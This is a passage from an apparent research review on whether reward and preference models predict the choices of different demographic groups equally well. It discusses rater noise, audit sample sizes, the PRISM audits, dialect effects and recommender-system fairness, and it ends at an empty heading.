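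*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same kind, analysed 404 people who had each completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. These figures probably understate the noise, because someone who answered six times by flipping a coin would still give their "usual" answer about 66 percent of the time.

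Keswani and colleagues also found that models predicted the least stable people less accurately than the most stable. The error rate was 16 points higher for the least stable when each person had a separate model, and 5 points higher when one model was trained on pooled data. The comparison is partly circular, because one of their two measures of stability was whether models fitted to a person's different sessions agreed, and people who are hard to model would also do badly on that measure. Still, a gap this large between people who differ in consistency could be mistaken for a serious failure of fairness.

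Choosing between kidney patients is very different from choosing between chatbot answers. The closest evidence on assistants comes from *PRISM-X*, in which Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the description of a good assistant they had written two years earlier. Ninety-two percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Their judgments of particular assistants were less consistent. After talking to four assistants, participants rated and ranked them, and the two methods produced the same favourite in only 68.8 percent of trials. Ignoring ties, the two methods put roughly 78 percent of pairs in the same order. Under the formula, this gives a ceiling of about 88 percent, although rating and ranking in one sitting is not quite the same as answering twice.

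Simulated users can't replace these repeat measurements. When Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o a participant's profile and the same four conversations, it picked that person's favourite 40.1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 cases in the original PRISM data where one person happened to rate two nearly identical exchanges. In 20 percent of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But PRISM's participants rated several answers side by side, so the other answers on the screen may have caused part of the change. A person's ratings can also change without changing which answer they prefer.

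Planned repeats would be better evidence, and they are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5 percent of items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. With 20 repeats, an estimate of one person's consistency would typically be off by about 9 percentage points, but pooling the repeats of 50 people would estimate the group's consistency to within a few points.

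### Whether consistency differs between groups

The best evidence on whether some groups answer less consistently than others comes from survey questions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 US adults the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and 79.5 percent of the answers matched. The most and least consistent groups differed by 5.2 points when people were grouped by political ideology, 3.9 by income and 3.5 by education.

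An AI model then predicted each person's answers, with the following gaps between the best- and worst-predicted groups, in percentage points:

| Trait | People's own consistency | Prediction from demographics | Prediction from interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 5.2 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Income | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Education | 3.5 | 6.9 | 2.7 |

With rich information about each person, the prediction gaps were no larger than the gaps in consistency, so noise might account for all of them, though similar sizes don't prove that the least consistent group was also the worst predicted. With demographics alone, the prediction gaps for ideology and education were larger than the consistency gaps. Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, so the formula for pairs doesn't apply directly to the 79.5 percent figure.

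Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics explained little or none of the inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests were. For this analysis, they measured how much a person's ratings varied across different requests on the same theme, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who thinks one kind of fraud is serious and another trivial would therefore count as inconsistent, even if they would repeat every rating when asked again. The PluriHarms analysis also included only 97 people, so it could easily miss differences between groups. It remains unclear whether demographic groups differ in how consistently they choose between assistant answers.

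Discarding inconsistent annotators would raise the noise ceiling, but it could also remove a point of view. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests.

### How many comparisons an audit needs

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 comparisons from a majority, and the model agrees with 65 percent of choices in both groups. The precision of the measured gap depends mainly on how many comparisons the minority supplies:

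| Minority comparisons | 95 percent interval on the gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points |
| 500 | ±4.7 points |
| 1,100 | ±3.5 points |
| 5,000 | ±2.5 points |

An auditor who measures no gap using 100 minority comparisons still can't rule out a nine-point gap in either direction. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true five-point gap, the auditor needs about 1,100 minority comparisons. Collecting more majority comparisons helps little when the minority sample is small. With 100 minority comparisons, even unlimited majority data would only narrow the margin of error to ±9.3 points.

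These figures assume that every comparison is independent, which is rarely true. A model that mispredicts a person once is more likely to mispredict that person again. If each person makes m comparisons, and ρ is the correlation between the model's successes on any two of them, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 comparisons per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The auditor would need about 2,200 comparisons from some 110 minority users, and the number needed from the majority would also nearly double. If five people supplied all 1,100 minority comparisons, these would be equivalent to only about 92 independent ones. The six comparisons that come from ranking four answers are not independent either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) allows for such dependence in its analysis of PRISM by calculating margins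 of error with the participant as the unit.

Comparing many groups creates gaps by chance. Suppose a model serves ten groups equally well, and the auditor's estimate for each has a standard error (typical sampling error) of 2 points, which takes about 570 independent comparisons per group. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates would average about 6 points. With two groups it would average 2.3 points, and with twenty groups 7.5. In one audit in twenty, the gap among the ten groups would be about 9 points or more.

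Li, Fang and colleagues report this kind of best-to-worst difference for traits such as religion. Gowaikar and colleagues define a similar measure for individuals, the maximal error gap, which is the difference in error between the worst- and best-predicted users. In one of their datasets, 22 people each made at least 500 comparisons of Montreal street scenes. If a model were 65 percent accurate for all 22 and were tested on 500 comparisons from each, the measured gap would still average about 8 percentage points by chance.

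An auditor can check whether a gap could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels. The auditor reassigns people to groups at random many times, keeping each person's comparisons together, and records the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups each time. A real gap should be larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones. When Park and colleagues ran this check on predictions of personality and of choices in economic games, most of the group gaps fell within the range that shuffling produced.

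### Missing names and guessed groups

Gowaikar and colleagues list five prominent datasets that don't record who made each judgment: Safe RLHF, Helpful and Harmless, WebGPT, ImageReward and AVA. Without that information, researchers can't calculate an agreement rate for a person or a group. They also can't find a person's repeated answers to estimate the noise ceiling, or correct for several comparisons from the same person to get a reliable margin of error. An anonymous number for each user would solve these problems without revealing names, but it would not show the user's demographic group.

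An auditor might guess the group from a cue such as a name or a style of writing. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of users, and the cue is right for 90 percent of people in both groups. Because the majority is much larger, half the people the cue assigns to the minority belong to the majority. If the errors are random, a true gap of 10 points will appear as a gap of about 4.9 points. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many comparisons.

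Errors in inferring users' race from their writing are unlikely to be random. A cue based on dialect identifies the people who use the most dialect, and a preference model may do worse on their requests than on those of others in the same group. If so, the audit would overstate the gap for the group as a whole. It would be measuring a gap between language varieties, which is worth knowing but differs from a gap between races.

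In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models six kinds of cue about a user's age, gender or race, including names, explicit statements and past conversations. The models' average answers were similar across cues, but the differences between groups varied. On one health question, Gemma 3 answered yes to everyone when given a past conversation and no to everyone who stated their gender. When given a name, it answered yes only to men. A researcher who tested only one cue could have concluded either that the model favoured men or that it treated everyone alike.

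Weeber and colleagues tested assistants' answers, not how accurately a preference model predicts choices, but a reward model also takes the request as input. A name in the request could therefore change the model's scores as well as help the auditor guess the user's group. The experiment used only names for which at least 90 percent of holders in North Carolina's voter records shared the trait the name was meant to signal. An auditor who followed this rule would guess wrong less often, but would leave out people with less distinctive names, whose preferences may differ.

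### Scores for text and images

Because labelled choices are scarce, some fairness studies of reward models instead compare the scores a model gives to text written by different groups, or to pictures of people from those groups. These scores show which groups' text or pictures a model scores higher, but they don't measure how well it predicts a group's choices.

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) treated researchers in eight disciplines as social groups. They had eight reward models score 2,000 abstracts from each discipline as responses to requests to write an abstract for a given title. Average scores differed significantly between disciplines for every model. Song and colleagues call this unfair because they assume the abstracts, all written by experts, are equally good.

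Nobody in the study chose between two abstracts. Suppose a reward model scores two physics abstracts 1 and 0 and two economics abstracts 5 and 4. It scores the economics abstracts much higher, but for each pair it predicts the same 73 percent chance that a reader will choose the first. Physicists and economists could agree with it equally often.

Scores for different requests do not share a common scale. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the Bradley-Terry formula, in which only differences between scores for the same request count. This undermines Song and colleagues' headline measure, which divides the largest difference between disciplines by the average score. For one reward model the result is −112 percent, because its average score happens to be below zero.

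Comparisons under the same request don't have this problem. *Bias at the End of the Score* used the same description to score matched images that differed only in traits such as race or gender. Two reward models, HPS and ImageReward, generally ranked pictures of white people highest. When the researchers used these models to improve generated pictures of Black people, race-classification software labelled more than 80 percent of the resulting pictures as white. If Black users prefer pictures of Black people more often than other users do, this bias would also make the models agree with Black users less often, but testing that would require data on those users' choices.

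Demir and colleagues instead changed the request, and found that a reward model called Skywork scored the same answer higher when the request mentioned a white person or a man. A uniform increase wouldn't affect which of two answers ranks higher, but this increase was larger for answers that an assistant had written to those versions of the request. The model's ranking of two answers may therefore depend on the race or gender in the request. The experiment didn't measure which answers users of each race and gender would choose, so it can't show whether this makes the model's predictions worse.

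### When choices and stated wishes differ

Even a large, well-labelled set of choices may not show what people want. Chen and colleagues studied 1,396 PRISM participants who had said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them before rating 29,347 answers. Participants rated helpfulness and factual content as most important, at about 90 out of 100 each. Yet length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with their ratings of the answers. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives received a rating 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for the other features and for which AI model wrote it.

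Chen and colleagues compared people's stated priorities with their ratings, and how well the two matched depended on how they measured each quality. They first used simple text features, such as the density of numbers and names for factual content. On average, people who said a quality mattered more did not give its text feature more weight in their ratings. But they did favour AI models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. So the apparent conflict between stated priorities and ratings came at least partly from text features that poorly captured what people meant by each quality.

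An audit's conclusions could therefore depend on the standard it uses. Suppose someone asks for accuracy and then picks the longer of two answers because it looks better informed. A reward model that favours length would predict that choice correctly, even if the shorter answer was more accurate. If one group relies on length more than another, the model could have a higher agreement rate for that group while giving its members less of what they asked for. Concrete requests may help an auditor notice this. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later, whereas participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much length mattered to them.

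PRISM also contains too little data on each person to measure individual tastes well, with a median of six conversations per participant. When Chen and colleagues estimated how much each person cared about various features from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Yet their statistical model indicated that people did differ in lasting ways, especially in their preferences about length. When people in simulations differed by the estimated amount, the correlations were similarly low, at 0.01 to 0.04. An auditor who searched data like these for people with unusual tastes could easily find none, even if there were many.

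## How large the gaps are in tests with real people

Few datasets record both what people chose and who they were, so most evidence about real users comes from the PRISM dataset. Reward models tested on it match the choices of some demographic groups more often than those of others. The typical gap between the best- and worst-served groups is about two points for gender, four for age, six for location and ten for religion, but some of the religious groups have fewer than ten members.

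### Who took part in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 people from 75 countries, 1,396 of whom went on to talk to chatbots. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to concern the participant's values or a controversial subject. At the start of each conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the same message, and the participant rated each answer out of 100. In later turns, the participant rated two answers from the model they had preferred at the start.

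Of those 1,396 people, 64 percent were white, 59 percent were native English speakers and 41 percent lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Non-religious people and Christians together made up 84 percent. The other religious groups were small, with 35 Jewish participants, 29 Muslims, ten Buddhists, six followers of folk religions, five Hindus and three Sikhs.

### Nine reward models, nine traits

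Li, Fang and colleagues tested nine freely available reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on these ratings. None of the models had been trained on data from PRISM's participants. For each of nine traits, the audit reports the gap in agreement rate between the best- and worst-served groups, along with a p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the model agreed equally well with every group.

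RM-Mistral-7B, for example, had gaps of 1.9 points by gender, 6.2 by ethnicity, 8.1 by location and 14.9 by religion. The table summarises all nine models, with gaps in percentage points:

| Trait | Groups compared | People in smallest group | Smallest gap | Median gap | Largest gap | Models with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 7 |
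| Employment | 7 | 43 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 8 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 9 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.1 | 4 |
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 16.1 | 8 |

Li, Fang and colleagues conclude that location, ethnicity and religion matter most. They also observe that larger models tend to be fairer, but caution that the models' training data differed too. The figures offer little support for a trend with size. Averaged over the nine traits, a 13-billion-parameter model has the widest gaps (6.6 points) and a 7-billion-parameter model has the narrowest (4.4 points). The 27-billion-parameter model has the smallest gap by age but the largest by religion.

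Training data may matter more. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7b started from the same language model, but their developers trained them on different comparisons. The gap by location is 5.1 points for Eurus and 8.1 for RM-Mistral, and the gap by religion is 9.9 points for Eurus and 14.9 for RM-Mistral.

### How much of this could be chance

A large gap can be weaker evidence than a smaller one. RISE-Judge, one of the nine models, has a 10.1-point gap by religion with a p-value of 0.22, so differences like these would appear in about one audit in five even if the model served every religion equally well. RM-Mistral has an 8.1-point gap by location, with a p-value far below one in a billion. The p-values differ because of group size. One religion group has only three people, all Sikhs, and can produce a wide gap by itself, while the smallest location group, the Middle East, has 43 people.

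The margin of error depends on how many comparisons each person made. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) converted PRISM's ratings into pairs and dropped the ties, which left 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people, or about 41 each. At that rate, three people supply about 125 comparisons. If a model agrees with 65 percent of their choices, the 95 percent margin of error is about 8 points in either direction, even if all 125 comparisons are independent.

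If a model's true agreement rate were 65 percent in all ten religious groups, the measured gap between the best and worst groups would still average about 7.5 points, because it compares the two most extreme estimates. The average would rise to about 13 points if the model's successes on any two of a person's comparisons had a correlation of 0.05. The nine measured gaps range from 7.8 to 16.1 points, so chance could account for most of their size.

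By the same calculation, the location gaps are harder to attribute to chance. Chance would produce an average gap of about 2.4 points between the nine regions, or about 4 points with the same correlation, but eight of the nine models have gaps above 5 points.

The p-values need a similar correction. Li, Fang and colleagues used Pearson's chi-squared test, which treats every comparison as independent, and they don't mention adjusting for repeated answers from the same person. With 41 comparisons per person and a correlation of 0.05, the test statistic is about three times too large. Dividing it by three as a rough correction leaves differences by location and by ethnicity significant in about six of the nine models, and differences by religion significant in about two.

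The number of tests is a smaller concern. Of the 81 tests (nine models by nine traits), 58 have a p-value below 0.05, while about four would by chance.

Even the more robust gaps in the audit are hard to interpret, for two reasons. PRISM has no planned repeat questions, so the audit cannot correct for differences in how consistently different groups rate answers. The audit also counts a participant who rates two answers equally as preferring the second. A reward model can match that supposed preference only by chance, so this rule tends to lower the agreement rate of people who often give equal ratings.

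### Which groups fare worst

The tables of gaps do not show which groups had the highest and lowest results. Small groups are the most likely to be at these extremes because their estimates vary most. Identifying the groups would therefore mean little for religion or for English proficiency, whose lowest category has five people.

In another test, the audit ranks groups by name using simulated answers. Li, Fang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to imagine being a member of each group and to answer controversial questions, such as whether to legalise internet gambling, in at most 50 words. A reward model then scored the answers. The resulting ranking does not show how well reward models predict real people. Among religious groups, answers written as a non-religious person averaged highest, at −6.33, and those written as a Buddhist or a follower of a folk religion averaged lowest, at about −7.23.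 Answers written as a non-binary person averaged −6.02, compared with −5.47 for a woman.

The test shows which of GPT-4o's impressions of a group the reward model scores highly. Those impressions may be stereotypes, and no Buddhist or non-binary person wrote or chose any of these answers.

Li, Fang and colleagues also checked their findings against CIVICS, a collection of statements by governments and other institutions in several countries on social issues such as disability rights. They report that a reward model's average score differed by country, from 0.65 for Australia and 0.70 for Canada to 2.24 for Italy. They take this as support for the regional gaps in PRISM. But CIVICS contains no choices between answers, so it cannot confirm that the model agrees with people's choices more often in some regions than in others.

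The CIVICS result fits poorly with the GPT-4o test, even as evidence of what reward models favour. Answers written as a North American scored near the top in the GPT-4o test, yet Canada comes second to last in CIVICS, below Turkey and Singapore. The differences in score may come more from the kind of text than from the country. In the paper's examples, the German statement is a translated government promise to make public buildings accessible, and the Australian one is a dry sentence from a health institute about tenancy support.

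### The same answers in another dialect

A reward model could also fail people because of how they write. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rejected Dialects* by comparing African American Language, which speech researchers often call African American Vernacular English, with what they call White Mainstream English.

The main test used RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models in which each item has a request, a better answer and a worse one. Removing programming questions left 1,843 items. Software rewrote each request and both of its answers, using ten rules of grammar and ten that imitate pronunciation through spelling. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The label for the better answer stayed the same.

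All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the rewritten items. Their accuracy started between 70 and 89 percent and fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average drop of 4. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In the PIN example, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave out a PIN in the mainstream version, but scored the refusal lower in the rewritten version.

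This gap is in input language, not in preference. No speaker of African American Language chose between the answers, and some of RewardBench's labels reflect nobody's choice, because the test set pairs a strong language model's answer with a weak one's. The experiment keeps the same answer labeled as better and measures how much the wording affects the model. The gap would not affect a Black user who writes in mainstream English, or a user with unusual tastes but conventional spelling.

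Some of the drop may come from awkward text. In an earlier evaluation of the spelling rules, linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated the rewritten texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

A second test by Mire and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible. They compared the scores reward models gave to the two versions of each text, without considering which answer was better. On the RewardBench texts, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. They then repeated the comparison with 2,365 texts, mostly tweets, that people had written in African American Language and other people had translated into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language version significantly higher, and two showed no clear difference. The models scored these texts without an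 accompanying request, which could have affected the results. Still, a general bias against the dialect should have appeared in both sets.

Four reward models were in both this study and the PRISM audit, and those with wider demographic gaps did not always lose more points on the rewritten items. RM-Mistral-7B has some of the widest gaps but lost only 2 points. Eurus-RM-7b has narrower gaps by ethnicity and location but lost 4. An auditor who wants to know how well a model serves Black Americans would need to measure both the demographic gaps and the loss on rewritten items.

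### Agreement with opinion surveys

Surveys offer much larger samples than PRISM. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) used survey data to compare the opinions implied by seven reward models' scores with those of real people. One source, OpinionQA, contains 493 questions from US opinion polls, with answers broken down into 60 demographic groups.

The method treats each option in a multiple-choice question as an answer for the reward model to score. A formula called softmax, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, turns the scores into percentages. Yang then measures the distance between these percentages and the share of a group that picked each option:

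alignment = average over all questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

A value of 1 means the two distributions are identical on every question, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible.

On questions drawn from PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another. Alignment varied far more between reward models than between groups, but the groups tended to rank in a similar order of alignment from model to model. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. People from the American South and people with less formal education ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

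A model can have high alignment with a group and still predict its members' answers poorly. Suppose 60 percent of a group answers yes to a question and 40 percent answers no. A reward model that scores the two options equally implies a 50/50 split, which is 10 points off, so its alignment is 0.9. Another model gives yes a 99 percent chance, which is 39 points off, so its alignment is 0.61. Yet the second model correctly predicts 60 percent of the group's answers, while the first can only guess and gets about 50 percent right.

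This may also help explain why groups rank similarly across models. If a model's scores for the options are fairly close together, it will align best with whichever groups are most evenly divided, regardless of what those groups think. The consistent ranking is therefore weak evidence that reward models share particular political or social views.

Yang also tested a simple remedy: telling the reward model whose opinion to reflect. One version of the prompt described the person's background, another instructed the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third imitated a survey question about the trait that defines the group. All three changed alignment by statistically significant but very small amounts, and most models aligned better with a group when given no such prompt. In a separate test of stereotypes, the prompts made two of the five reward models more likely to favour stereotyped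 sentences.

That result fits the evidence that demographic traits reveal little about individuals' preferences, but it does not show that reward models cannot use information about a user. These seven models had no training in doing so, unlike the personalised models that learn from a user's past choices. Yang gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer models may respond more to such prompts.

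### Whether the answers differ enough to reveal disagreement

Chance and differences in how consistently people choose can make the gaps in PRISM look too large, but the answers users were offered may make them look too small. Religious and secular users, for example, may choose alike when every answer is secular. When 21 language models answered the everyday requests in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, their English answers covered the preferred values of only 41 percent of participants.

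In the same survey, a participant's country accounted for little of the disagreement over values. This gives some reason to doubt that national differences in values explain the location gaps in PRISM. Participants in different regions may instead have asked about different topics or differed in how consistently they answered.

Zhang and colleagues then examined whether PRISM's answers vary enough to teach a model such values. They discarded the participants' ratings and had GPT-4o act as a user who always chose the answer closer to one value, such as tradition. They trained assistants on those simulated choices and compared them with the untrained versions. Assistants trained on PRISM's original answers reflected the chosen value better than the untrained versions only about half the time, so the training had almost no effect. When the researchers replaced the answers with sets that a language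 model had deliberately made diverse, the trained assistants reflected the value better roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time.

PRISM's real participants would have been even harder to learn from than the simulated user, who was perfectly single-minded. The failure therefore has to come from the answers, which are too alike on this dimension, so PRISM may understate agreement gaps between people with opposing values. The experiment covers only two dimensions of values, though, and PRISM's answers may vary more in length, tone or quality.

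The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues built in response, would support a better audit. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the survey's five countries. Most of the answers being compared come from prompts that ask for diversity. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, versus 1 percent in PRISM. The median participant made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, counted the same way.

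At least ten people also judged the answers to each of 2,582 shared requests, whereas PRISM's participants each wrote their own requests. An auditor can therefore use the shared requests to compare how well a model predicts different people's choices among the same answers. But the people who judged them came from a data-labelling platform in five countries, so an audit would still miss most of the world's smaller groups.

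### From the reward model to the finished assistant

A gap in a reward model matters to users mainly if it changes the assistant they talk to. Some effect seems likely, because Mire and colleagues cite earlier research that found preference training affected language models' performance unevenly across varieties of English. Measuring the effect requires varying whose preferences are used in training and then testing the resulting assistant.

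Sana and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in February 2026. They wanted to know whether an assistant would reflect the US public better if its raters resembled the US public. They trained versions of Llama, a family of open language models, on PRISM using direct preference optimisation, a method that trains an assistant on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The versions differed in whose comparisons they used:

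- The full version used all 1,394 raters without weighting.
- The reweighted version also used everyone, but gave more influence to raters from groups that were scarcer in PRISM than in the US population.
- The panel version used 145 raters, drawn by a lottery like those that select citizens' assemblies, who matched US adults on seven traits, including age, ethnicity and religion.
- The US version used 230 raters from a subset that PRISM's creators had selected to represent the United States.

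Sana and colleagues compared the results using 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the assistants' answers by how well they followed that principle.

With the largest Llama model, the reweighted version beat the full version 52.0 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 50.6 to 53.4. The panel version beat the full version 61.8 percent of the time and the US version 57.6 percent.

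The reweighted version's result casts doubt on whether representative raters explain the panel version's 61.8 percent. Sana and colleagues prove that the reweighted version's training objective equals the panel version's objective averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. If demographic balance were responsible for the gain, the two versions should have improved by similar amounts, but the reweighted version gained 2 points over an even split and the panel version gained nearly 12.

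Something else about the panel must have helped. Versions with fewer raters did better. The one with 145 ranked first, followed by the one with 230 and then the two with 1,394, of which the reweighted one did slightly better. The smaller datasets were also repeated more often in training, because all versions received the same number of updates, which meant two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the panel's. Sana and colleagues shortened the training of the two smaller versions so that their parameters moved about as far as the others', and the order stayed the same. But no version used 145 raters picked at random, which would have shown directly whether representativeness mattered.

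The choice of panel may also have been lucky. Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel, and their confidence intervals reflect variation in the rankings, not in who is on the panel. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, yet the version trained on the whole panel did better by American principles than the version trained entirely on the US subset.

The 52.0 percent is therefore the more informative figure. Making PRISM's raters demographically representative changed the finished assistant slightly, in the expected direction. It is unclear who benefited, because GPT-5.2 judged every answer against principles that a broad sample of Americans had agreed on. An assistant could follow those principles more closely without becoming better for the groups whose weight had increased. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to ask members of those groups to compare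 the two assistants.

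## Whether the cause is too few examples or unusual tastes

If a reward model agrees with people in one region less often than with people elsewhere, that region may have supplied too few comparisons, or its people may want different things. When everyone shares one model, collecting more comparisons fixes only the first problem.

To separate the effect of too few examples from that of unusual tastes, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed. They could take a group that the model predicts well, delete a random nine-tenths of that group's comparisons and retrain the model. The group's tastes would be unchanged, so any loss of accuracy would come from the missing data. Or they could compare the model's accuracy for people who supplied equal amounts of data but differ in how many others share their tastes. Ordinary audits, such as the one of nine reward models on PRISM, don't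 include either test.

### Equal data, unequal errors

Gowaikar and colleagues studied three datasets that identify each user. The largest, Pick-a-Pic, contains over 500,000 comparisons in which a user chose between two pictures generated for the same request. They tested PickScore, a reward model trained on these choices, which receives the request and the picture but no information about the user.

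PickScore's accuracy for individual users showed no clear trend with the number of training examples they had supplied. It averaged 60.0 percent both for users in the training data and for users outside it. Among users with more than 20 test comparisons, it averaged 65.4 percent for those in the training data and 64.2 percent for those outside it. Supplying comparisons made little difference, as one would expect from a model that cannot tell users apart. But if a whole community with its own taste in pictures were missing from the data, accuracy could be low for its members without changing these averages much.

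Accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent across users, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Much of this is sampling noise. If a model were right 60 percent of the time for everyone and each person had three test comparisons, individual results would have a standard deviation of 28 points. Among users with more than 20 test comparisons, the standard deviation was 18 points, and noise alone could produce about 10. Subtracting the noise variance from the total variance leaves a real spread of roughly 15 points. That figure could be lower, because Pick-a-Pic has about 14 comparisons per request, so a user's test comparisons may not be independent.

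The Jester collection of joke ratings comes closer to the second test, because all 1,000 selected participants had rated the same 100 jokes and so had supplied the same amount of data. The model predicted a single score for each joke and applied it to every user. The worst-predicted fifth of users had 4.8 times the error of the best-predicted fifth. Over ten rounds of training, the average error fell while the worst user's error rose, as we would expect if the model was fitting a common taste that some people did not share.

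The ratio of 4.8 compares squared errors, so the typical miss was only about 2.2 times as large. The researchers also picked the 1,000 people with the most diverse ratings, which makes the gap larger than it would be in an ordinary sample. Equal data rules out a difference in the number of examples as the cause, but people who rate erratically or use the ends of the scale more also have larger errors. When Gowaikar and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings with a different method, the ratio fell to 2.8, so part of the gap came from how people used the scale rather than which jokes they found funny.

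To summarise such differences in one number, Gowaikar and colleagues borrow the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. In their version,

Gini = average difference in error between two randomly drawn users / (2 × average error)

A Gini coefficient of 0 means the model has the same error for every user, and a value near 1 means a few users have nearly all the error. Suppose half the users have an error of 20 percent and half have 40 percent. Two random users differ by 20 points half the time, so the average difference is 10 points. The coefficient is that difference divided by twice the average error of 30 percent, which is 10/60, or 0.17.

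The same users have accuracies of 80 and 60 percent, and a coefficient calculated from accuracy would be only 10/140, or 0.07. The paper uses accuracy for Pick-a-Pic and error for Jester, so the two datasets are not necessarily equally unequal even though both coefficients are 0.14. The printed values also look too small. If one fifth of users has 4.8 times the error of another fifth, the formula gives at least 0.15 however the rest are distributed, and Jester's reported average and spread suggest a value nearer 0.3. The calculation may have counted each pair of users once instead of twice.

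The third dataset, AI-EDI-Space, has 19,990 comparisons of Montreal street scenes by 22 people. The model's accuracy differed by about 7 points between the best- and worst-predicted people, no more than chance would produce in a sample this size. The model was right only about 51 percent of the time, so it had barely learned anyone's preferences, and its results provide little evidence about either cause.

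### Age and gender in recommender systems

Recommender systems provide far more evidence. They are the oldest preference models in wide use, and they learn from what people watched, bought or played. Most of the systems studied use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar records. To test a system, researchers hide some of each person's choices and check how high the hidden items rank in the system's list. A common score for this, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1.

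In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) compared the accuracy of film and music recommendations by age and gender. They found differences between groups that "sometimes, but not always" correlated with group size, and the largest group did not always get the best recommendations.

They also tested two explanations for the gaps. According to *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, the number of items each person had rated or played did not explain them. After adjusting for the number of ratings, an analysis notebook from Boise State University, where Ekstrand worked, still shows higher accuracy for men on the film data. But when the researchers resampled the training data to include equal numbers of men and women, the gender gap shrank substantially. Discarding men's data adds no information about women, so this suggests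 that the proportions in the data contributed to the gap. Balancing the celebrity photographs had a similar effect. However, a gap can also shrink because predictions for the larger group get worse, so the smaller gap alone doesn't prove that predictions for women improved.

Which groups get the most accurate recommendations can depend on how researchers measure accuracy. In *The Demographics of Cool*, Ekstrand and Pera (2017) first used the standard method and found moderately higher accuracy for the dominant groups. When they used a method that corrects for the popularity of items, several smaller groups, particularly by age, had much higher accuracy than the dominant ones. The standard method counts a recommendation as correct only if the person had already chosen that item, so a film that someone would love but has never seen counts as a mistake. This favours people who watch what everyone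 else watches. It is unclear which method better reflects what users experience.

Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2022), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated the analysis with a different algorithm. They used MovieLens-1M, which has a million ratings by 6,040 people, and a dataset of nearly 360,000 users of the music site Last.fm. Recommendations were better for men than for women on both datasets. On Last.fm, they were also better for people from countries with more users in the data, but they did not tend to be better for people from wealthier countries.

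Neophytou and colleagues divided Last.fm users into age groups of roughly equal size and found that recommendation accuracy declined steadily with age. Older people also used the service less. Of those aged 34 and over, 24 percent were in the lowest of seven usage bands, compared with 11 percent of those aged 18 and under. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict how good each person's recommendations would be. Usage was the best predictor, followed by how popular the person's choices were. Age, country and gender were weaker predictors.

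### Inactive users and users with niche tastes

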